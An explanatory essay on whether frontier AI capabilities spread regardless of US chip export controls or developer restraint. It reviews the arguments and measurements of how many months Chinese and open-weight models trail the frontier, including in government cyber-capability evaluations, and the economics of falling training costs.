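# Whether frontier language model capabilities spread regardless of export controls or restraint

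## The claim that advanced AI will spread whatever anyone does

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. A model can drop out of this class within months as others build better ones. In 2026, the developers that reach new capabilities first are mostly American, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their closest followers are mostly Chinese. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and some American developers have held back or delayed models on safety grounds. Critics of both policies often object that others will soon build the same thing anyway.

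This objection is now routine in American politics. In September 2026, a CNN interviewer asked Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, about a call by the heads of leading AI companies for a global slowdown. Johnson replied, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the people calling for the slowdown, partly agrees with Johnson. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first.

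Amodei and Johnson draw different policies from the same worry. Amodei wants laws that slow the frontier down and tighter chip controls. Johnson wants no such laws, but told reporters two days after the interview that companies should slow down if they want to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). This exception is odd, because China would gain as much from a voluntary slowdown as from a compulsory one of the same length. Others use the claim to argue against chip controls. "Any single point of control will be circumvented", according to *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House.

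### What goes into a frontier model, and how it travels

Developers need compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models), algorithms (the methods for designing and training them), data and skilled people. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, ranks compute first and says that the other three are useless without enough of it. Anthropic has an interest in that ranking because it competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for chip controls. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) also listed energy as an input and said that China meaningfully lagged only on compute.

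Compute is the hardest of the four to move across a border. The best chips are physical objects from very few suppliers, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for making them. But developers can rent chips and use them in another country. 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it in suitcases holding 15 hard drives each. They planned to train the model in Malaysia and fly back with it, so the chips never had to enter China.

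Algorithms spread far more easily. Researchers publish them, blog about them and take them along to new jobs. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, also mentions San Francisco house parties as a channel. Finding new algorithms takes many experiments, which require compute, so a developer short of chips can easily adopt existing methods but still struggle to discover new ones.

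Data is nearly as mobile. According to ChinaTalk, leading developers pay a premium for new specialised datasets and training environments (sets of tasks on which a model practises), but vendors often sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply some months later. A follower can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), the policy researcher Lizzi Lee said that Washington has put great effort into controlling inputs, above all chips, and is only now discovering that it may have to treat models' outputs as technology transfer too.

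AI researchers take years to train but can relocate quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work. The United States depends on the same pool. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) cite a count in which more than two-thirds of the top-tier researchers working in the United States trained abroad.

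A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights. Once a developer publishes them (open weights), anyone with enough hardware to run the model has the capability and can skip the four inputs almost entirely.

### Diffusion and adoption, controls and restraint

Diffusion here means the spread of a capability to developers or countries that did not have it, and adoption means wide use of AI in an economy. Many writers use "diffusion" for both, which is confusing because a country can trail in one and do well in the other. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese national programmes for putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices while the country's best models remain several months or more behind. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, and cite the Chinese share of traffic on OpenRouter,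 a service that passes users' requests to many different models. That share rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. The rise is evidence of adoption but only weak evidence about capability, since a free or cheap model can attract a lot of traffic while being half a year behind.

The distinction also matters when assessing danger. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who expect AI to change the economy slowly, point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that businesses must reorganise themselves before a new capability affects output or jobs. An attacker does not have to wait for that reorganisation, so the risk of misuse depends on diffusion.

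An export control is a legal requirement to hold a licence before sending goods, software, technology or access to certain foreign parties. American AI controls covered chips and chipmaking machines until 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everybody. The department later reversed the ban on one of them, Fable 5. Restraint is a developer's or government's choice to withhold, delay or slow a capability it could have. For example, The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reported that Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay the main training run of a new model by at least six weeks. Pacing is restraint that slows capability gains without stopping development.

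A chip control hinders the follower and lets the leader continue at full speed, whereas a leader that paces itself gives up some of its lead. Evidence that chip controls leak is therefore not evidence that pacing would fail, or vice versa.

### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest form of the claim is that nobody can prevent the spread at all. Chatham House's line about circumvention seems to suggest this, as does the argument in Global Times' *Jensen Huang saga to speed China's AI self-reliance*, a commentary in Chinese state media, that each new American restriction simply "forces a different kind of breakthrough". But both pieces also accept that controls have some effect. Chatham House recommends several layers of control at once because getting round all of them would be much harder, and Global Times concedes that containment makes Chinese innovation harder. This added difficulty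 usually makes advances slower or more expensive.

A more careful version of the claim, held by Kapoor and Narayanan, accepts that controls cause delay but says the delay is too brief to matter. They argue that nuclear non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such physical bottleneck. In their view, states can match the frontier within months, so restriction can gain "a few months" at most, and governments would do better to invest in resilience, meaning the capacity of systems such as hospitals and power grids to withstand attacks. The comparison with uranium is somewhat hasty, since advanced chips are also physical and scarce. It works better for trained models, which anyone who has the file can copy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling who builds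 what becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

The mildest version is that delay is useful for some capabilities. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", a limited time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner distinguishes two aims a government may have. The first is to limit who can train the most advanced models of the day, which requires enormous computing clusters that are hard to hide. The second is to keep some fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of everyone's hands for good. Because the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly, the second aim means policing smaller and smaller computers. Toner writes that chip controls are useless against a person with eight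 processors in the basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit the number of frontier developers.

Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan hardly disagree about the facts. They all expect dangerous capabilities to spread and want society to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan even accept that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time. Much of the dispute over whether spread is inevitable is about how valuable a delay of a few months would be.

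### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case against holding back runs like this:

1. Others will reach the capability without the leader's help.
2. They will do so soon.
3. The delay that controls or restraint could add is too short to be useful.
4. The leader loses more by holding back than it gains.

The premise depends heavily on the words "without the leader's help". ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The second figure is based on a roughly sixteenfold American advantage in compute, which past trends suggest should be worth a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation recovers about half of that lead. These numbers are rough and rest on thin evidence. If they are close to right,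 Chinese progress owes a good deal of its present speed to American help, though even a country 14 months behind eventually reaches the same capabilities. A follower that stalled after losing the leader's chips and outputs would be strong evidence against the premise, while one that matched a frontier model using domestic chips and no access to American models would be strong evidence for it.

Sometimes nobody else can step in. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner described a reported plan to supply the United Arab Emirates with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Companies argue in such cases that China will offer the same deal if America refuses. The interviewer objected that China cannot make the chips, and Toner agreed.

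Whether others arrive "soon" depends on when they reach the specific capability in dispute. Estimates of the general lag are mostly around half a year, but these average over many tests, and the lag in a single area such as hacking can be much longer or shorter. Public release dates are also an unreliable guide when a leading developer keeps its best model in-house for months. A lag of years on a dangerous capability, or a gap that kept widening, would be evidence against the premise.

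Whether a delay is long enough to be useful depends on what people need to do in that time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners so that defenders could go first, and predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". By Anthropic's account, the developers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. This is evidence against the third premise, although it comes from the company that made the decision. Rebuilding the security of a power grid takes longer than patching a browser. Making AI systems reliably safe may take longer still, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes for an extra year or two to do it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that even limited or temporary restraint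 can make a significant difference.

The last premise compares downsides, which differ by policy. The fear about slowing down is that rivals that don't will overtake the leader. Senior Chinese figures give that fear some support. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, in The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Evidence that followers slow down when they have less to copy would weaken it. The fear about chip controls is that they create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made that case to Congress in December 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*. Huang sells the chips, but Mueller's *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* argues much the same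 without that interest. Testing the argument would require estimating how fast Chinese chipmaking would have grown without the controls, and Anthropic notes that Beijing launched major chip programmes years before them.

Few people say how large a lead would be enough to allow slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking policy people in Washington and getting no clear answer. If every lead is considered too small to allow slowing down, no measurement of the lead can count against the premise.

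The third and fourth premises are also in tension. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts." If every month counts when the leader slows down, it is hard to see why a few months should count for nothing when controls hold back the follower. Both premises could hold if a few months are too short to protect hospitals from hackers but long enough to decide a contest between great powers. But then chip controls that delay a rival would start to look worthwhile.

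### Why "it spread" does not mean "controls failed"

In November 2026, new American rules required data centres abroad to hold a licence before supplying Chinese clients with significant computing power. *Jensen Huang is back*, in The Straits Times, reported that two days after the announcement the Chinese technology company Tencent said reduced access could lengthen the development of a future version of its Hunyuan model. In a hypothetical case where the rules delayed the model from June to October, the capability would still have spread, but someone who looked only at the release would miss the four-month delay.

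Arguments about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model startled markets in January 2025, often overlook when it would have built the model with all the chips it wanted. Without knowing that, we can't tell from the release alone whether it weakens the case for export controls. Chatham House counts the controls' failure to stop the release against them. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written within weeks of the release, denied that it undermined the case for them.

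A Chinese lag doesn't prove that controls work, either. Brookings lists limited capital alongside the chip controls among the reasons Chinese developers are short of compute, and capital would have been limited under any export policy. Tencent's warning is a forecast from a company that has reason to want the new rules removed.

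## How far behind the followers are

Estimates made in 2026 put the followers three to ten months behind, and a few commentators said the gap had almost closed. Much of this disagreement arises because analysts compare different groups of models, use different tests and have different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

### Gaps in score and gaps in time

A score gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's best results on the same test on the same day. If the best American model solves 80 percent of a set of tasks and the best Chinese model solves 70 percent, the gap is ten points. Ten points may be a month of progress on one test and two years on another, so a score gap alone is a poor guide to how soon the follower will reach the leader's current score.

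The usual way to measure the gap in months is to take the follower's best score today and find how long ago the leader was at that level, according to Dborin's *Prediction*, a blog post from the AI company Doubleword. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counts this as a lag of 4.3 months.

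The method measures how long followers took to reach levels the leader has already passed. A government deciding whether a model should be withheld wants to know how long others will take to match that model, which nobody can measure until others have matched it. The past lag is a good guide to the future lag only if followers advance as fast as the leader.

A follower's lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows by a day every day between releases, then falls by weeks or months when the follower releases a new model. A measurement taken on launch day therefore understates the follower's average lag.

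### Whom the figures compare

The gap between American and Chinese models is usually close to the gap between closed and open ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, while the American frontier models are closed. But the two gaps can differ, because Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed and some American companies publish weights. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed frontier, and the best Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind.

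Companies also have models they have not released, and nobody outside the companies can measure how far ahead of the released models these are. Published lags run from one public release to another, so they leave out the time a leader spends testing or holding back a finished model. If a leader keeps a model in-house for three months and a follower releases an equally capable one five months after the leader's release, the follower is eight months behind, minus the time it spent testing its own model.

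Epoch AI warns that unreleased models may make its estimates too low. Its list of record-setting models for 2026 has GPT-5.4 Pro in March, GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Claude Fable 5 in June. It does not include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April.

### Four months, six or seven

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number. Its scale fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

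For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and counts how long it had been since the best American score was at or below that level. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It ranged from four months to 14 months, and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released more than eight months earlier.

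Epoch AI found that open models were an average of four months behind between January and May 2026, with an average score gap of 8 points (90 percent confidence interval, 7 to 11). In October 2025, it had measured a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

The four-month lag and the 8-point gap seem inconsistent. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points should take about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

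Most of the difference comes from the definition of catching up. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, so an open model that is probably a little worse can still count. When Epoch instead requires the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rises to six months.

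The remaining month probably arises because the frontier moves in jumps, while the conversion assumes a steady climb. In the data from May, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release on 20 April 2026. The first closed model to pass that level, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had done so five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the score gap widened from about 6 points to almost 8, but the time gap grew by only three days.

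Six months is the better estimate of the lag, but it might plausibly be as short as four months, which is a useful figure for someone such as a defender planning for a bad case.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first model to pass that score, on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind the frontier at launch. It was also just over 5 points below the best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, and at 14 points a year that gap also comes to 4.4 months. By mid-August no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3, and the lag was back above five months.

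Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in late October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 on the index and still trailed two other American models. If Chinese developers had released nothing after July, they would have been seven to eight months behind by then. They did release newer models, so this is an upper limit.

### DeepSeek V4 and the eight-month figure

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public. These were PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, and a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

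To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI fitted these values to all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight, and scaled them so that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day before V4, scored 1260. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4's odds of solving a given task.

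V4 performed about as well as two-month-old American models in DeepSeek's own tests, but only about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, in CAISI's tests. The results varied a lot by field. V4 scored 97 percent to GPT-5.5's 100 in one mathematics contest, but 46 percent to GPT-5.5's 79 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known public tests, which could explain the discrepancy. V4 came within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software engineering test, but fell 34 points short on PortBench, a private one. However, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern, scoring 73 percent on the public test and 41 percent on the private one. OpenAI may tune its small models to public tests too, or PortBench may be harder and so separate strong models from weaker ones that score similarly on SWE-Bench Verified.

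Broader evidence is also ambiguous. *How far behind are open models* measures how long open models took to match scores that closed models reached first, across 17 benchmarks and usually at intervals of 5 percentage points. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Part of this difference is probably due to open developers tuning their models more aggressively for public tests, as Epoch AI also suspects. But all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so it is hard to separate the effect of keeping questions private from the effect of testing reasoning. Testers keeping their questions secret also tend to run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

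The LessWrong analysis speculates that the gap is even larger in real work, because developers train on the kinds of task that make good benchmarks and the big closed companies have more customers to learn from.

CAISI's figure also drew criticism because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasted CAISI's chart of a widening gap with an index from Artificial Analysis, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant.

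The conflict of interest is real, but it isn't clear whether it would bias the estimated lag up or down. The department might want a large lag to show that its controls work, or a small one to justify tightening them. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, but outsiders can't check PortBench in the same way.

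The best check on CAISI's eight-month estimate is Epoch AI's scores, which are independent of the department. V4 scored 149.2, slightly below GPT-5's 150. By the strict rule, V4 was eight and a half months behind on its release, which agrees with CAISI. But Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, scored 151.0 and was only five months behind. A difference of less than 2 points changed the lag by three and a half months because the frontier had barely moved between August and November 2025. CAISI described V4 as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but on Epoch's scores V4 was probably not the best one available.

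### Lags in hacking

For anyone preparing for misuse, the lag in hacking ability matters more than the general lag. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones meant for people with over ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second kind was a simulated attack on a company network. One such attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert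 about 20 hours, AISI estimates. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks, and a model may get stuck on them because it plans poorly over long tasks rather than because it hacks poorly.

Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the company AiEnsured predicted that "soon there won't be a gap at all", according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. AISI was more cautious, noting that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and that its results did not show whether open models would make similar jumps.

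By July 2026, Kimi K3 had not matched the leading American models at cyberattacks. AISI and CAISI tested it together within a week of its launch and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They achieved the test's most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it in any.

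Kimi K3 did better on the 32-step network attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so success does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

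UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months. They switched off the American models' safeguards, so they compared the models' capabilities rather than what a criminal could easily get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the practical gap for misuse may be smaller than the scores suggest.

NDTV reported that within hours of its launch, the same model had topped a coding leaderboard on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. On Epoch's general index, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind. The three results give very different impressions of how close Moonshot had come.

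Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which had predicted this spread. In October, Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

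These two results are closer than they look, because six to seven months before mid-October is roughly mid-March to mid-April, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Barry's measurement also came a few weeks later, which gave the lag more time to grow. Hacking is not unusual in this respect. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag of about seven months for a September test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

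### What the same money buys

Most estimates of the lag leave out price, and open models are often much cheaper. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28, counting only tasks that both solved reliably. An attacker with a fixed budget could run V4 about 45 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 had a smaller price advantage, at $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

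The comparison is less favourable to followers when the American model is small and recent. CAISI compared V4's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, which scored slightly lower overall (749 against V4's 800). V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 mini about five weeks before V4, so buyers could get similar ability at a similar price from either country at nearly the same time.

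### Why a percentage gap can mislead

Some of the most widely quoted gaps are given as percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.

The 2.7 percent is a lead of 39 points in Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. On Arena, users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the ratings summarise these votes. If one model has a rating D points higher than another, the chance that a user prefers its answer is

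P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For D = 39, this gives about 0.56. Users would prefer the American model's answer in roughly 56 of 100 comparisons, a small advantage.

The percentage means very little, because Elo ratings have no natural zero and predicted win rates depend only on the difference between two ratings. Stanford's figure comes from dividing the 39-point gap by a rating of about 1,450. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the win rates would stay the same but the gap would fall to 1.6 percent, while subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to almost 9 percent.

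Votes also measure what users like, which depends only partly on capability. Someone asking for help with an email may have no reason to notice that one model is much better at finding software flaws. This may be why the Stanford report shows the two countries trading the lead several times since early 2025, while every frontier model on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

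Bloomberg Intelligence put China's AI gap with the US at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, linked the fall to the release of GLM-5.2. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a new record low of about 3 percent.

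When a test is scored from 0 to 100, the gap between leaders and followers has to shrink as the leaders approach 100 percent, even if the followers are as many months behind as before. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's V4 was within 3 points of GPT-5.5 in all three mathematics contests but trailed it by 33 points on the abstract puzzles. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore argues that each generation of models needs its own benchmarks. On tests suited to their generation, V3 nearly equalled GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

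### The figures from late 2026

The score gap was wide again by November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compared American and Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a range of benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently revised the index, adding tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse.

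The article suggested that the lag could grow to nine months if distillation becomes harder. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had estimated three to six months in September. Nobody has measured a nine-month lag for the best Chinese models of late 2026. Tom's Hardware also presented Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months, which is for hacking only, as a gap in general intelligence.

In early December, Raschka put the same Kimi model three months behind the frontier, also based on Artificial Analysis scores. An 18-point gap and a three-month lag fit together only if the frontier gained about 18 points in three months, in which case the leaders' large lead in capability would be a short one in time.

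Dborin had used the same index to predict that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, the same day for which Raschka calculated the three-month lag. A few large releases by the leaders are enough to move the point where the extrapolated trend lines for leaders and followers cross.

### Size and trend

| Measurement | Comparison | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
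| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the strict rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, nine benchmarks | April 2026 | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, 17 benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
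| Raschka | Open and closed models, general index | December 2026 | 3 |

Most of these lags are between four and eight months. The longest come from private tests, and the shortest from public releases and generous rules for what counts as a match. Counting unreleased models would lengthen all of them. Even ten months is soon by most standards, so the premise that others will soon reach the same general level of capability is well supported. Followers sometimes appear to have caught up on a single leaderboard, but they still trail on broad benchmark measurements.

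The trend is much less clear. The lag certainly fell between May 2024, when Chinese models were 14 months behind, and January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 matched some of o1-preview's scores after about four months. Since then the measurements have disagreed. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's figure for open models rose from three months to four, and *How far behind are open models* found that the gap had been growing since R1. These changes are too small to establish that followers are steadily catching up or falling behind, because switching to a stricter rule or testing a different Chinese model from the same week changes the measured lag by at least as much.

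Followers can also fall further behind in capability while their lag in time stays constant. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 14 points a year afterwards. A follower seven months behind was therefore about 3.5 points short at the old pace and is about 8 points short at the new one.

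## Why a given capability gets cheaper while the leader stays ahead

A capability that only a few companies can afford to build usually becomes affordable to many others some years later, yet the same few companies may still be ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute both outcomes to the fact that money spent on training buys more every year. They adapted the idea from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), who concluded in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* that if AI systems needed less data, large firms might well gain more than small ones.

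### From money to performance

A developer spends a sum of money, i, on training compute. The money buys a number of operations, b, which are the individual calculations a chip carries out:

b = f_h(i)

The function f_h is the price performance of the hardware. The operations in turn buy performance, p:

p = f_a(b)

Here f_a is algorithmic efficiency, and performance means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Putting one formula into the other gives

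p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

where f_c is compute efficiency, or how much performance a given sum spent on training compute buys. The framework assumes that the developer has enough data.

Chips and algorithms both improve with time. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that chips for machine learning doubled their operations per dollar about every two years, and that better image-recognition algorithms halved the operations needed for a given result every nine months. Together these imply that the cost of a fixed result falls about 3.6-fold a year. In practice, the cost of training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy fell at nearly the same rate, about 3.8-fold a year, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

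Suppose that a sum i* buys performance p* this year, and that compute efficiency is higher next year at every level of spending. Next year, i* will buy more than p*, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Because performance rises smoothly with spending, some smaller sum will then buy exactly p*, which is the access effect. Both effects come from the same upward shift in the curve of performance against spending.

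If training costs fall threefold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $410,000 in five years. A university could then afford it. But by then $100 million will buy what would cost $24 billion today, so a company that still spends $100 million will be far ahead of the university.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the same process with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. The large investor reaches a new capability first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the other two have reached more advanced capabilities. As long as all three benefit equally from the improvements, their ranking stays the same.

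### How fast training needs fall

Hardware progress is easier to measure than progress in algorithms and data, which reduces the compute developers need to reach a given capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay, gives a best guess that this compute requirement falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The essay adds that this guess is rough enough that it might change from one day to the next.

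The interval is wide because few developers publish their training compute and because benchmarks become too easy to be useful for long-run comparisons. Some estimates also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. As a simpler check, the essay compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two took about as much compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, which suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

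Some of the measured gain comes from distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger one. Researchers usually count only the new model's compute, so the result looks like a big improvement in efficiency. A follower with no stronger model to learn from would not get that part of the gain.

Better data accounts for another part. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer model designs with those from newer datasets. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model. The datasets ranged from a 2019 collection of web pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection from 2025. Data contributed more, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that most progress in those years was just data engineering. Anyone can download UltraFineWeb, so at least some of these gains reach followers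 quickly.

### Gains that depend on scale

The framework assumes that all developers benefit from efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that developers with more compute may benefit much more.

Researchers took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and removed later improvements to the design one at a time to measure how much compute each had saved. Most had cut the compute needed by less than half. They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

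Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more at larger scale. For someone training with only 10^16 operations, the total gain may have been about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

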